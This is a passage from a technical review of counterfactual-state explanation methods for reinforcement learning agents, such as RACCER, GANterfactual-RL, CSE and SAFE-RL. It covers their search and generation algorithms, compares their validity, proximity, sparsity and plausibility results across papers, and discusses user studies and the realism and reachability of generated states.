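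2. Try every available action there and add the resulting states to the tree. If an action can have several outcomes, sample from them.
3. Calculate the loss for each new state. To estimate $S$, replay the path from the query state ten times and count how often the agent chooses $a'$ at the end.
4. Update the average values of all actions on the way back to the root.

In the first step, the UCT rule (Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees) chooses the action:

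$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left\{ V(n, a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n, a)}} \right\}$$

$V(n,a)$ is the average value of the states that followed action $a$ at node $n$. A higher value means a lower loss. $N(n)$ is the number of times the search has visited node $n$, and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times it chose $a$ there. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours actions that the search has rarely tried. After 100 visits to a node, the square root is 0.30 for an action tried 50 times and 2.15 for an action tried once. The search therefore still tries actions with poor early results, but less often than those with good early results.

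With six actions, 300 rounds add at least 1,800 states and require at least 18,000 replays. If the search spread these states evenly, it would cover all 1,554 paths of up to four actions but few longer ones, so it needs the UCT rule to find longer paths. Ten replays per state give only a rough estimate of $S$, since a path that works 80% of the time will work in all ten replays about one time in nine.

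At the end of the search, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss. This validity filter is necessary because the loss weighs success against other properties, so a short path that the agent is very likely to take can have a low loss even if the agent never chooses $a'$ at the end of it. The filter checks the state that came up when the search built the tree, so it can accept a state that the path rarely leads to. $S$ is high for such a path, but RACCER still returns the state if no other valid one is left.

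If no state in the tree passes the filter, the user gets no explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a dragon in the rightmost column, where a well-trained agent never has a reason to go LEFT. RACCER also can't show a change that can't happen during a game. The dragon doesn't move, for example, so no explanation will show how the agent would react if the dragon were one row lower.

### What could change next, and what would have had to differ earlier

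The tree search needs a lot of computation when there are many actions, because it tries all of them whenever it expands a node. The bike-sharing network has 250 combinations of stations and amounts, so 300 rounds would produce 75,000 states to evaluate. Gajcin and colleagues' software library includes two variants, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, that replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II.

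NSGA-II keeps a population of candidate paths. In each generation it creates new paths by combining pieces of existing ones and randomly changing some actions, then keeps the best of the old and new paths. It doesn't need the weights, because it never adds the three measures together. A path beats another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. In the dragon example neither path beats the other, since chopping is shorter and more certain while walking is more probable under the policy. Both can survive, and the user could see both. On the bike network, however, each method returned only one state per query. Gajcin and colleagues used 100 paths and 24 generations there, or about 2,400 evaluations. RACCER-Advance took about 35 seconds per explanation, compared with over three minutes for the tree search.

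RACCER-Advance starts from the query state, like the original, and searches for what could change next so that the agent decides differently. RACCER-Rewind looks for a change in the past. It goes back $k$ steps along the recorded path to the query state and searches from there for another sequence of actions that ends in a state where the agent decides differently.

Suppose the agent was in column 2, row 1 two steps before the query state, and there was no wall in row 3. It could get a clear shot by going DOWN twice or RIGHT twice. It went DOWN twice, but a wall went up in front of it. RACCER-Advance would suggest walking around the wall or chopping it. RACCER-Rewind could show that if the agent had gone RIGHT twice, it would now be above the dragon and would shoot.

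It could also go back and replay the same two moves. If no wall goes up this time, the agent shoots, although it has done nothing differently. In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) notes that a backward counterfactual can come from different behaviour or from different chance events in the past. A user needs to know which, because they can learn what the agent could have done better only from different behaviour.

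The two variants, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, appear to come from this thesis, since Gajcin and Dusparic left explanations about past decisions to future work in their first paper on RACCER. Gajcin presents the variants and the tree search as three algorithms for the same measures. She finds that they struggle when there are many actions, as on the bike network.

*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already presented a matching pair, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind. A semifactual is an "even if" explanation, which shows a situation that differs as much as possible from the original but still leads to the same outcome. In Gajcin's example, more rain in the past would not have made a farm's fruit heavier, and more watering in the future won't either.

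*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) also searches for sequences of actions, but it starts from a failure and looks for what the agent could have done to prevent it. The method therefore explains the outcome, and need not find a state in which the policy chooses a particular action.

### What each method requires

| Method | Where the candidates come from | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | recorded play | recordings, and the agent's internal vector for each step |
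| Hand-defined edits | a programmer's list of changes | game variables that one can edit |
| STACHE | all combinations of variable values, nearest first | a state made of discrete variables, and an agent that one can query on any of them |
| Policy distillation | gradient descent on a list of objects | images and matching lists, and a way to draw a list as an image |
| RACCER and RACCER-Advance | paths from the query state | a simulator that one can reset to that state, and the agent's action values or probabilities |
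| RACCER-Rewind | paths from an earlier state | the same, plus a record of the steps before the query state |

Most environments can only reset to the start of an episode, but RACCER has to return to the same intermediate state thousands of times. For the bike network, Gajcin and colleagues had to write a function that restores such a state. They also made sure that the agent receives its input in the same format after a state is restored as it did during training, because a change of format could change its action.

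Gajcin tested the three versions of RACCER on gridworlds and on simulations of driving, farming and bike sharing. They could in principle work on Atari games, because emulators can save and restore a game. But Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders agent chooses a new action only every seven frames, so a path of 20 actions covers 140 frames, or a little over two seconds of play. In that time the agent can dodge a bullet or shoot an enemy or two. A state with a very different enemy formation would be out of reach, even if that were the one that would explain the agent's choice.

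## How are success, closeness and plausibility measured?

Researchers compare methods by averaging a few scores over hundreds or thousands of generated counterfactual states. Validity is the share of generated states in which the agent chooses the target action. Proximity measures how small the total change from the query state is, and sparsity measures how few pixels or features changed. Plausibility is the share of states that obey the rules of the environment. Saulières counts only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states, but their developers define these scores differently, so a sparsity of 0.7 is good in one paper and poor in another.

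### Three formulas and an alien

Huber and colleagues evaluated GANterfactual-RL with formulas that later papers on agents partly took over. If $N$ is the number of generated states and $N_T$ the number in which the agent chooses the target action, then

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}$$

An image of $W \times H$ pixels with three colour channels consists of $S = 3WH$ values between 0 and 255. For a query state $s$ and a counterfactual state $s'$,

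$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_1}{255 \cdot S}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{S}$$

The first norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the second counts the values that changed. The divisor $255 \cdot S$ is the largest possible total change, from an all-black image to an all-white one. Both scores are 1 for an unchanged image, and sparsity here means the share of values that did not change.

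A colour frame of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 values, which can change by at most 19,584,000 in total. The table compares three edits to such a frame. The last row is for a frame in which 5% of the values are lit, with an average brightness of 150, and the rest are black.

| Edit | Total change | Proximity | Sparsity (unchanged share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase an alien of 8 by 8 pixels (192 values change by 200 each) | 38,400 | 0.998 | 0.9975 |
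| Shift every value by 1 | 76,800 | 0.996 | 0 |
| Blank the whole screen | 576,000 | 0.971 | 0.95 |

Proximity is nearly the same for an edit that a player would notice at once and one that nobody could see, and even an empty screen scores 0.97. Nearly every method will score above 0.99 because Atari objects are small and their backgrounds mostly stay the same. Sparsity completely separates the noticeable edit from the invisible one, but it counts a change of 1 in a pixel's value the same as a change of 200.

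The scores only make sense together. A method that always returned the query state would have perfect proximity and sparsity but a validity of 0. A method that ignored the query state and returned the same recorded state whenever the target action was "left" could have a validity of 1. Even high scores on all three don't guarantee a meaningful counterfactual. Qu and colleagues' attack on Breakout agents, which changes two or three numbers in an input of 25,600, would score at least 0.9999 on both proximity and sparsity and would count as valid whenever it produced the target action.

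### GANterfactual-RL against CSE (2023)

Huber and colleagues tested both methods on three Ms. Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents. One Pacman agent was rewarded with the game's normal score, which gives the most points for blue ghosts, one only for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. The Space Invaders agents came from Olson and colleagues, and one of them could not see its own ship. In each table cell, the first number is for GANterfactual-RL and the second is for CSE.

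| Agent | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity (unchanged share) | Seconds per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal score | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.73 / 0.33 | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Pacman, power pills | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pacman, staying alive | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.011 / 6.180 |
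| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.011 / 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL did better in every comparison. For four of the five agents, CSE's validity was at or barely above what a generator could get by ignoring the target action. If every action is the target equally often, a generator that draws the same frame for every target will match the agent's response for exactly one of them. It would therefore score 1 in 5 (0.20) on Pacman and 1 in 6 (0.17) on Space Invaders.

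As expected, all ten proximity scores lie between 0.992 and 0.998. Subtracting a score from 1 and multiplying by 255 gives the average change per value in brightness steps. For the first Pacman agent, this is about 0.8 for GANterfactual-RL and 2.0 for CSE, so CSE changed the picture more than twice as much.

Together, the two closeness scores give the average size of a change. GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the values for this agent, by an average of only about 3 steps out of 255, which is too little to notice. The average for CSE is also about 3. Most of the changes that sparsity counted in Pacman must therefore have been slight differences in the redrawn maze, and the score reflects how exactly a generator copies the background more than how many ghosts or pills it altered.

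To measure the effect of cleaning the dataset, the researchers also trained GANterfactual-RL for the first Pacman agent on uncleaned data and tested it on the same cleaned test set. Validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and the unchanged share from 0.73 to 0.50, while proximity and speed stayed about the same. The test set contained similar numbers of states for every action, so rare actions had more weight than they have in play. Uncleaned data should hurt most on these actions. Other factors matter too. The highest validity in the table, 0.70, came from Space Invaders, where the researchers did not balance the actions. The lowest GANterfactual-RL score came from the Pacman agent with the smallest dataset, about 40,000 states. This is consistent with the amount of data mattering but doesn't prove it, because this agent also learned with a different algorithm.

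### RACCER against GANterfactual-RL (2023)

Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods using 500 queries on the dragon board and 400 on Frozen Lake, a grid in which a move from an icy cell sometimes fails. They write that they adopted the earlier formulas. They describe sparsity as the number of unmodified features, but their formula gives the share of features that changed, so lower is better. The three measures in the last rows are the ones RACCER minimises. The numbers are for fully trained agents.

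| Score | Dragon board: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon board: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity of the answers | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Realistic answers | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proximity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sparsity (changed share) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
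| $R$, length of the path | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| $F$, unlikeliness of the path | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $S$, uncertainty of the outcome | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER has a validity of 1.0 by design, because its search discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose the target action. A fairer comparison counts unanswered queries as failures, which makes RACCER's lead smaller than it is in the validity row. RACCER then succeeded on 75% of the dragon queries, compared with 58% for GANterfactual-RL, and on 81% of the Frozen Lake queries, compared with 46%.

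Many of the unanswered queries had no good answer. On the dragon board, RACCER found nothing for 123 queries, and in 80 of these the target was an action that a trained agent would never take in that state. That leaves 43 real failures, or 8.6% of all queries. On Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 unanswered queries were of this kind, which leaves 5 failures out of 400, or 1.25% (the paper incorrectly gives 0.0125%). GANterfactual-RL produced a state for these queries too, but it is not clear that this is better than returning nothing.

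RACCER's proximity and sparsity averages leave out the queries for which it found no counterfactual, so they don't cover the same queries as the averages they are compared with. The missing queries may well be the ones whose nearest counterfactual is farthest away. Gajcin and Dusparic were surprised that RACCER scored better on these two measures, since it doesn't optimise them. They suspect that GANterfactual-RL does worse because Huber and colleagues designed it for images.

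For the last three rows, the researchers scored a GANterfactual-RL state by building a tree of possible play from the query state and looking for the generated state in it. If the state was missing, they assigned the worst value, 1, so scores of 0.98 to 1.0 mean that they almost never found it. RACCER's $R$ of 0.13, multiplied by the maximum path length of 20, gives an average path of between two and three actions.

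They repeated the test on agents trained for a tenth of the time. They hypothesized that such agents act partly at random, which blurs the boundaries between the action domains that GANterfactual-RL has to learn. On Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and its changed share rose from 0.61 to 0.81. On the dragon board, its validity barely changed (0.55), but only 47% of its states were realistic. RACCER's answers stayed about as close to the query state as before, but it answered only 43.5% of the Frozen Lake queries.

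### SAFE-RL against both (2024)

Samadi and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with three agents (DQN, PPO and A2C) in five environments. They retrained CSE and GANterfactual-RL for each, repeated every experiment three times and reported the mean. They describe proximity as the mean value of the modified pixels, so lower is better, and sparsity as the share of pixels changed. The table shows the range over the three agents.

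| Environment | Method | Validity | Changed share | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | CSE | 81–100% | 89–99% | 2.3–13.0 |
| | GANterfactual-RL | 74–78% | 59–80% | 2.4–3.6 |
| | SAFE-RL | 99–100% | 49–58% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Roundabout | CSE | did not converge | | |
| | GANterfactual-RL | 28–82% | 100% | 0.006–0.073 |
| | SAFE-RL | 60–100% | 45–48% | 0.7–0.9 |
| Pong | CSE | 71–96% | 92–96% | 4.0–5.6 |
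| | GANterfactual-RL | 66–85% | 57–82% | 1.0–1.4 |
| | SAFE-RL | 94–100% | 56–61% | 0.8–1.1 |
| Space Invaders | CSE | 71–100% | 53–71% | 5.4–8.1 |
| | GANterfactual-RL | 30–35% | 20–24% | 0.9–1.2 |
| | SAFE-RL | 46–57% | 14–20% | 0.6–0.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | CSE | 76–100% | 90–93% | 16.4–18.2 |
| | GANterfactual-RL | 25–41% | 72–74% | 3.2–5.7 |
| | SAFE-RL | 39–43% | 56–57% | 1.5–1.7 |

SAFE-RL beat GANterfactual-RL on validity and changed share in all 15 combinations of agent and environment, and on average change in 12. But CSE had higher validity than SAFE-RL for every agent in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, which contradicts Samadi and colleagues' claim of superior validity. They attribute CSE's higher scores to overfitting. CSE changed the agent's action but drew the same scenes repeatedly, which would make it much like the method imagined above that shows the same situation for every question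 about "left". The closeness scores support this explanation, because in Ms. Pacman CSE changed over 90% of the pixels and its average change was around ten times SAFE-RL's.

The roundabout results are a real case of the shift in the alien example. GANterfactual-RL had by far the smallest average change but changed every pixel, the worst possible result on the other score. Its average change for the DQN agent, 0.014, also seems too small for a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, adding one car that covers 200 pixels and differs from the road by 100 would raise the average by 0.1 in a frame of 448 by 448 pixels. The published examples include a car that the method generated, so Samadi and colleagues probably used another scale for the average change, perhaps from 0 to 1, where 0.014 corresponds to 3.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

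They also used two scores from image generation, and lower is better for both. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated and real pictures using features that a neural network extracts from them, and LPIPS uses such features to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. The researchers concede that SAFE-RL improved these scores only marginally, and the FID values are hard to trust. SAFE-RL's FID in Space Invaders is 0.064, 7.129 and 0.074 for the three agents, a roughly hundredfold difference. On the motorway, CSE had the best FID for the A2C agent (0.088, against 1.290 for SAFE-RL) while changing 89% of the pixels.

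### Why validity differs so much between papers

Two of these papers tested the same methods on the same games and got very different results. In Space Invaders, GANterfactual-RL reached a validity of 53–70% in the test by Huber and colleagues and 30–35% in the one by Samadi and colleagues. CSE reached 17–18% in the first test and 71–100% in the second, so it looks nearly useless at changing the action in the first but like the best method for this game in the second.

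The input is part of the explanation. Huber and colleagues test with four copies of one frame, which can by itself change what the agent does. This may matter less than expected, at least in the motorway environment. Without the two saliency terms in its loss, SAFE-RL still generated four frames and had a validity of 77% for the DQN agent, compared with 74% for GANterfactual-RL, which used copies of one frame.

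The test sets differ too. For Pacman, Huber and colleagues removed duplicates and tested on 10% of the states for each action. For Space Invaders, they drew 500 states per action and deleted every copy of these from the training data. Samadi and colleagues set aside 10% of their recorded states for testing. If they drew these at random, many test states were nearly identical to training states, because consecutive frames hardly differ, and a method that memorises scenes would do well.

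A method's chance of succeeding by luck depends on the number of actions. It is one in three for Samadi and colleagues' Pong agents and one in six for Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues removed four redundant actions from Ms. Pacman (such as "up and right", whose effect depends on the situation) and kept five. With all nine as targets, some of them nearly interchangeable, validity would be lower for pictures of the same quality.

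Finally, the papers tested different agents. Huber and colleagues used Olson and colleagues' A3C agents for Space Invaders, while Samadi and colleagues used agents from a standard software library. An agent that rates two actions almost equally will switch between them after a tiny change to the state. In one motorway state, Samadi and colleagues' DQN agent rated "stay as it is" and "accelerate" as equally good, so almost any edit could have changed its choice. Validity figures can therefore rank methods within one experiment, but a 59% in one paper can't be compared with a 75% in another.

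### Plausibility rules and the bike network (2026)

Measures of validity, proximity and sparsity have a common core, but measures of plausibility don't. Gajcin and Dusparic found in their survey that some researchers measure the distance to the nearest real example, others the density of examples on the way there, and others the fit to a model trained on the data. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods in machine learning generally, takes the last approach and estimates how probable the altered input is under a statistical model of the data. This requires no knowledge of the game's rules, but it measures how common a state is rather than whether it is possible, so a rare but legal position scores badly. It also needs a dataset, which an agent that learns by playing doesn't come with.

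Studies of gridworlds have used hand-written rules instead, so the score depends on how strict the rules are. On Frozen Lake, Gajcin and Dusparic counted a state as realistic if it contained an agent and a goal. Every state generated by GANterfactual-RL passed, even those for the undertrained agent, in which the generator had changed 81% of the features. On the dragon board, which has stricter rules, 76% passed.

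In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues used rules to judge plausibility in a more realistic system, the simulated bike-sharing network. Their agent, trained with PPO, loses 100 points for every bike that a customer wants and can't get, and 0.01 points for every bike it moves. Out of 306 states from a run, they selected the 100 with the largest difference between the best and worst actions. They asked all four methods in their library, EARL, for a state in which the agent would choose a different action, without specifying which one. A state was plausible if it obeyed the three capacity rules, which limit how many bikes a station can hold, lend out and be short of.

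| Score | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER (tree search) | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training before first use | 50,000 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time per explanation | 0.00073 s | 191.2 s | 34.82 s | 70.66 s |
| Proximity (higher is closer) | 0.5671 | 0.5567 | 0.5666 | 0.5596 |
| Sparsity (changed share) | 0.6879 | 0.3113 | 0.57 | 0.5934 |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
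| States per query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of queries for which a method produced an explanation. It is much higher here than RACCER's 75% on the dragon board, probably because the question is easier. With 250 possible actions, sending seven bikes instead of six counts as a different decision, though at 0.01 points per bike the agent has little reason to prefer one to the other. A state that causes such a switch is a correct answer but explains very little, and none of the scores would reflect that.

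Gajcin and colleagues write that RACCER did slightly better than the others on proximity, but in their table it has the lowest value and GANterfactual-RL the highest. The gap is only 0.01, so neither the text nor the table supports a ranking. Under Huber and colleagues' formulas, each changed feature can lower proximity by at most its share of the total, so RACCER, which changes 31% of the features, can't score below 0.69. Its reported 0.5567 must come from a different scaling. Sparsity is easier to interpret. Out of 38 features, GANterfactual-RL changed about 26 on average and the tree search about 12.

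The training time is given as "around 16h", but the table lists 50,000 seconds, which is 13.9 hours. Rounding may explain the difference, which hardly affects the comparison. In 50,000 seconds, the tree search could produce about 260 explanations, RACCER-Rewind about 700 and RACCER-Advance about 1,400. If fewer explanations are needed, searching takes less computing time overall than training a generator. Someone waiting for an answer may still prefer the generator, while someone who keeps retraining the agent may prefer a search, since the generator would have to be trained again each time.

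The three searches score 100% because they return only states that the simulator produced. GANterfactual-RL scores 82%, so nearly one in five of its states was impossible, for example because a station had more bikes than docks. The true share of impossible states is probably higher, since the rules apply to each station separately. A state with twice the network's actual number of bikes would pass if every station had room.

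### What one gives up for a better score

In these experiments, every method either returns some states that don't change the agent's action as requested or returns no state for some queries. Someone using a generator could remove the failed states by running the agent on each generated state, as a search does, but some queries would then have no counterfactual.

There is also a trade-off between validity and closeness. The easiest way to make an agent turn left is to show it a situation completely unlike the present one, and CSE came close to doing this in Ms. Pacman. High validity is therefore suspect when a large share of the frame has changed, as is excellent closeness when validity is low. Huber and colleagues define proximity for every generated state, including failures, so if a generator often leaves the frame nearly unchanged, its failures raise its average closeness.

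Diversity has received little attention, although a person who sees only one of several valid counterfactual states can draw too narrow a conclusion, as on the dragon board. Gajcin and colleagues define diversity as the number of states per query and the average distance between them. All four methods returned a single state for each query, so there was no distance to measure. Gajcin and colleagues nevertheless report that RACCER-Rewind's states were more diverse than the others'. This would make sense if they compared states across queries, but such a comparison doesn't measure how many reasons a user sees.

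The scores also don't measure whether important objects are still in the frame. Saulières reproduces a CSE frame that is supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pacman is missing from it. In the alien example, deleting an object that small worsened the proximity score by only 0.002 and the sparsity score by 0.0025.

It is also unclear whether people prefer the states that score well. Samadi and colleagues argue that sparser states allow better comparisons and so better understanding, but they ran no user study. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption outside reinforcement learning. They used 85 valid counterfactuals for three classifiers, which predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of 167 people rated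 12 of the counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers then calculated seven metrics for the same counterfactuals.

Over all three datasets, sparsity and proximity had almost no correlation with the average rating (below 0.1 in size). Only one metric had a significant correlation, of 0.31. It compares how close the altered input is to real examples of its new class and to examples of other classes. For mushrooms, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes, but for obesity they seemed to prefer richer explanations, and for heart disease the researchers found no pattern. Combining several metrics predicted the ratings poorly as well. (The printed rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so these preferences have the stated direction only if the researchers reversed the scale first. The weakness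 of the overall correlations doesn't depend on it.)

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, and its tables of 13 to 22 features are very different from Atari frames. It also measured opinions, and people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Still, the results are a reason to ask people before treating a sparser state as a better explanation.

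### Who sets the weights?

Most of these methods minimise a weighted sum of several terms, and the weights determine how validity is traded off against closeness. Researchers set the weights once, before any user asks a question such as "why not left?", and the user never sets them.

Researchers have chosen the weights in different ways. Olson and colleagues adjusted CSE's main weight by hand, while Huber and colleagues kept the weights of StarGAN. Gajcin and Dusparic gave RACCER's three measures equal weights, which treats the longest allowed path as equally bad as a path that never leads to the target action. Samadi and colleagues write that they set theirs "heuristically". For the rival method CSE, they searched over the sizes of its internal codes and kept the configuration with the best results. The score used to choose that configuration matters, because a search that favoured validity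 could have selected the overfitted versions that they later criticised.

Samadi and colleagues tested how much two of their loss weights matter for the DQN agent on the motorway. They switched the fuse loss, which penalises changes outside the salient regions, and the saliency-prediction loss on and off.

| Fuse weight | Saliency-prediction weight | Validity | Changed share | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
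| 0 | 0 | 77.4% | 78.2% | 2.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 94.5% | 77.1% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 81.4% | 55.5% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 57.9% | 1.56 |

With the fuse loss on, adding the other term raised validity by almost 19 points and made the states slightly less close. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone checking an agent before deployment might insist on validity, while someone comparing two pictures by eye might accept more failures to get cleaner edits. The test covers one agent and only weights of 0 and 1, so we can't tell from it whether a weight of 0.5 or 3 would have been better.

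The evolutionary variants of RACCER search without weighting the measures. Gajcin and Dusparic's survey describes the same approach in supervised learning, where it gives the user a set of counterfactuals with different strengths. On the bike network, however, each variant returned a single state per query, so it had to use some rule to choose one path from the set, and that rule determined the trade-off between the measures, as weights otherwise would.

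## Do the states look real, and could the game reach them?

GANterfactual-RL's 82% plausibility score on the bike network counted the states that broke none of the capacity rules. A state can obey such rules and still be one that the game would never produce from the situation under explanation. Researchers who call a state realistic may have any of four properties in mind:

- Realism: the frame looks to people as if the game had produced it. Olson and colleagues call this "fidelity".
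- Plausibility: the state obeys the rules of the game.
- Reachability: some sequence of actions leads from the query state to this state.
- Policy fidelity: the agent's own play would lead there. Gajcin and Dusparic call this "fidelity" too, so the word has two meanings in this small literature.

The dragon board shows that a state's looking real and the game's being able to reach it are separate properties. In the query state, a wall stands between the agent and the dragon, and the agent goes UP. Someone asks why it doesn't SHOOT. Each of the altered boards below might make it shoot.

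| Altered board | Looks real? | Obeys the rules? | Can the game get there? | Would the agent's play get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall drawn half transparent | no | no | no | no |
| Second dragon directly above the agent | to a newcomer | no | no | no |
| Dragon moved to the top of the agent's column | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wall removed | yes | yes | yes, with one CHOP | no, it walks round walls |
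| Agent moved to the cell above the dragon | yes | yes | yes, in three moves | yes |

The dragon never moves during a game, so no sequence of actions leads from the query state to the board with the dragon at the top of the agent's column. But another game could start with the dragon there, so a state that cannot be reached from the query state may still be possible.

Any state the agent's own play leads to is reachable, and any reachable state obeys the rules. Realism is a separate property because it depends on the viewer. People can mistake an illegal frame for a real one or doubt a frame taken straight from the game.

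### How real people found the frames

Olson and colleagues tested realism with 30 people who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Each played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images in random order. Ten images came from the game, ten from CSE, and ten from an ablated version of CSE that draws a frame from the agent's internal vector alone. The scale ran from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"), with 4 meaning "more than half real" and 5 "most parts real".

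The average rating was 1.93 for the ablated version, 4.00 for CSE and 4.97 for the real frames. Olson and colleagues compared CSE with the real frames using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and checks whether the differences in one direction outweigh those in the other. They reported no statistically significant difference (p = 0.458) and concluded that the generated frames looked close to the real game but were not perfect.

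This doesn't show that the two kinds of frame look equally real. A p-value of 0.458 means that if people saw no difference, about 46% of such studies would still give a result at least as far in the tested direction. A study with too few people or very noisy ratings can produce a high p-value even when the true difference is large. To show that two things are practically equal, researchers have to decide which difference is too small to matter, perhaps half a point, and then show that the data rule out a larger one. That requires a confidence interval, and Olson and colleagues give neither an interval nor the spread of the ratings. The gap they measured, 0.97 points, is about a fifth of the scale's range.

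The p-value is also hard to reconcile with the averages. Suppose the test compared each person's average rating of the CSE frames with their average rating of the real ones. If the individual gaps varied by about one point around their mean of 0.97, then with 30 people p would be far below 0.001. For p to be near 0.458, the rank sums in the two directions must be nearly equal, as they would be if, for example, nine people rated the real frames 3.5 points higher and the other 21 rated them 0.1 points lower. Such a pattern is possible but strange, and the published test may have compared something else.

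The averages are probably the better guide. CSE's frames looked far more real than those of the ablated version, and somewhat less real than the game's own. Participants had doubts even about the real frames, which scored 4.97, so a generator could match the game without getting near 6.

The participants rated single images of one game on whether they looked fake. They were not asked whether the number of enemies was possible, or whether the game could have reached that screen from another. So a clean image with one enemy too many could have scored as high as a real frame.

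### Two submarines, missing shots and other artifacts

The clearest illegal frame that Olson and colleagues published is from Seaquest and shows two submarines, which never occurred in the training data. They explain that, given the altered inputs, the generator's best prediction was to place a submarine at both locations. Probably the code for the query state still encoded the submarine's old position, while the new action probabilities usually occurred with a different one. As with the smudged bullet, drawing something in both places then gives a lower squared error.

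Anyone who has played Seaquest would spot the second submarine, but few viewers would notice a second torpedo. Olson and colleagues mention that the game allows only one torpedo on the screen at a time, so a frame with two is also illegal. Ratings by people who have played for five minutes are therefore a poor substitute for checking frames against the rules.

The opposite problem occurs when small objects vanish. Even with loss clipping, the shot in Space Invaders occasionally disappeared from CSE's frames. The game often has no shot on screen, so such a frame looks normal and is legal. The game may even be able to reach it, for example if the shot hits something. Tests of realism, plausibility or reachability would not reveal that the generator had failed to draw the shot.

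Olson and colleagues did not think most of these artifacts were a major obstacle for their participants, and suggest that an explanation may not need perfect realism to be useful. The Ms. Pacman study by Huber and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They didn't ask for realism ratings, but some participants complained about artifacts, both in CSE's frames and in GANterfactual-RL's. One participant who saw GANterfactual-RL's frames found the counterfactuals somewhat helpful but wrote that "they would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts". Huber and colleagues suspect that visual quality is one reason their participants were not more satisfied with the explanations, but they didn't test this by varying the quality of the frames.

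The display may have added to the problem. Participants moved a slider that blended the query state into the counterfactual state pixel by pixel. If the generator had moved a ghost, the ghost would appear in both places at half strength halfway along the slider. So even if both frames were perfect, the ones between them would have been impossible.

A picture that passes every test may still be an illegal input by the time it reaches the agent. Huber and colleagues, for example, give the agent four identical copies of one picture, which a game where something is always moving could never produce.

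### Why closeness can mislead in a game

A counterfactual state is supposed to be close to the query state, and most methods measure closeness by features or pixels. Gajcin and Dusparic argue in their survey that this is misleading in sequential tasks, because two states can look almost the same even when the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. In Frozen Lake, for instance, the agent may need many attempts to reach an adjacent cell because moves from icy cells can fail.

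A state can also be easy to reach but look very different. When Pacman eats a power pill, all the ghosts turn blue, which changes many pixels at once. In their paper on RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic add that some features change by chance, whatever the agent does. A feature-based distance counts such changes even if they don't affect the agent's choice, so using it can rule out a state that is only one or two actions away.

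They conclude that a counterfactual has to be attainable, because someone who works to bring about a state will lose trust in the system if the state can't happen or doesn't have the promised effect. In one of their examples, the state's features include the goal's coordinates, so a method that looks for small changes may well move the goal. If the rules fix the goal in place, nobody can act on that explanation.

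Their gridworld tests suggest that this is a common problem for generated states. Most of GANterfactual-RL's boards obeyed the rules, but hardly any were found within 20 actions of the query state. On the dragon board, roughly three quarters of all the generated boards were therefore legal but unreachable within that limit.

These figures may overstate the problem a little. A missing board may still be reachable by a longer path, or after a wall or tree has grown back in an unlikely place that the search didn't include. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute many of the illegal boards to the generator often adding or removing trees and walls, which they describe as outside the agent's control.

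Elashkin and Grumberg, by contrast, deliberately include unreachable states in STACHE's search to test the policy's logic in situations that ordinary play may never produce.

### Advising a person and diagnosing a network

The two positions suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gajcin and Dusparic themselves distinguish developers, who want to verify a system before deployment and find out whether it relies on accidental correlations, from people without expertise, who want, among other things, to know how they could get a different decision.

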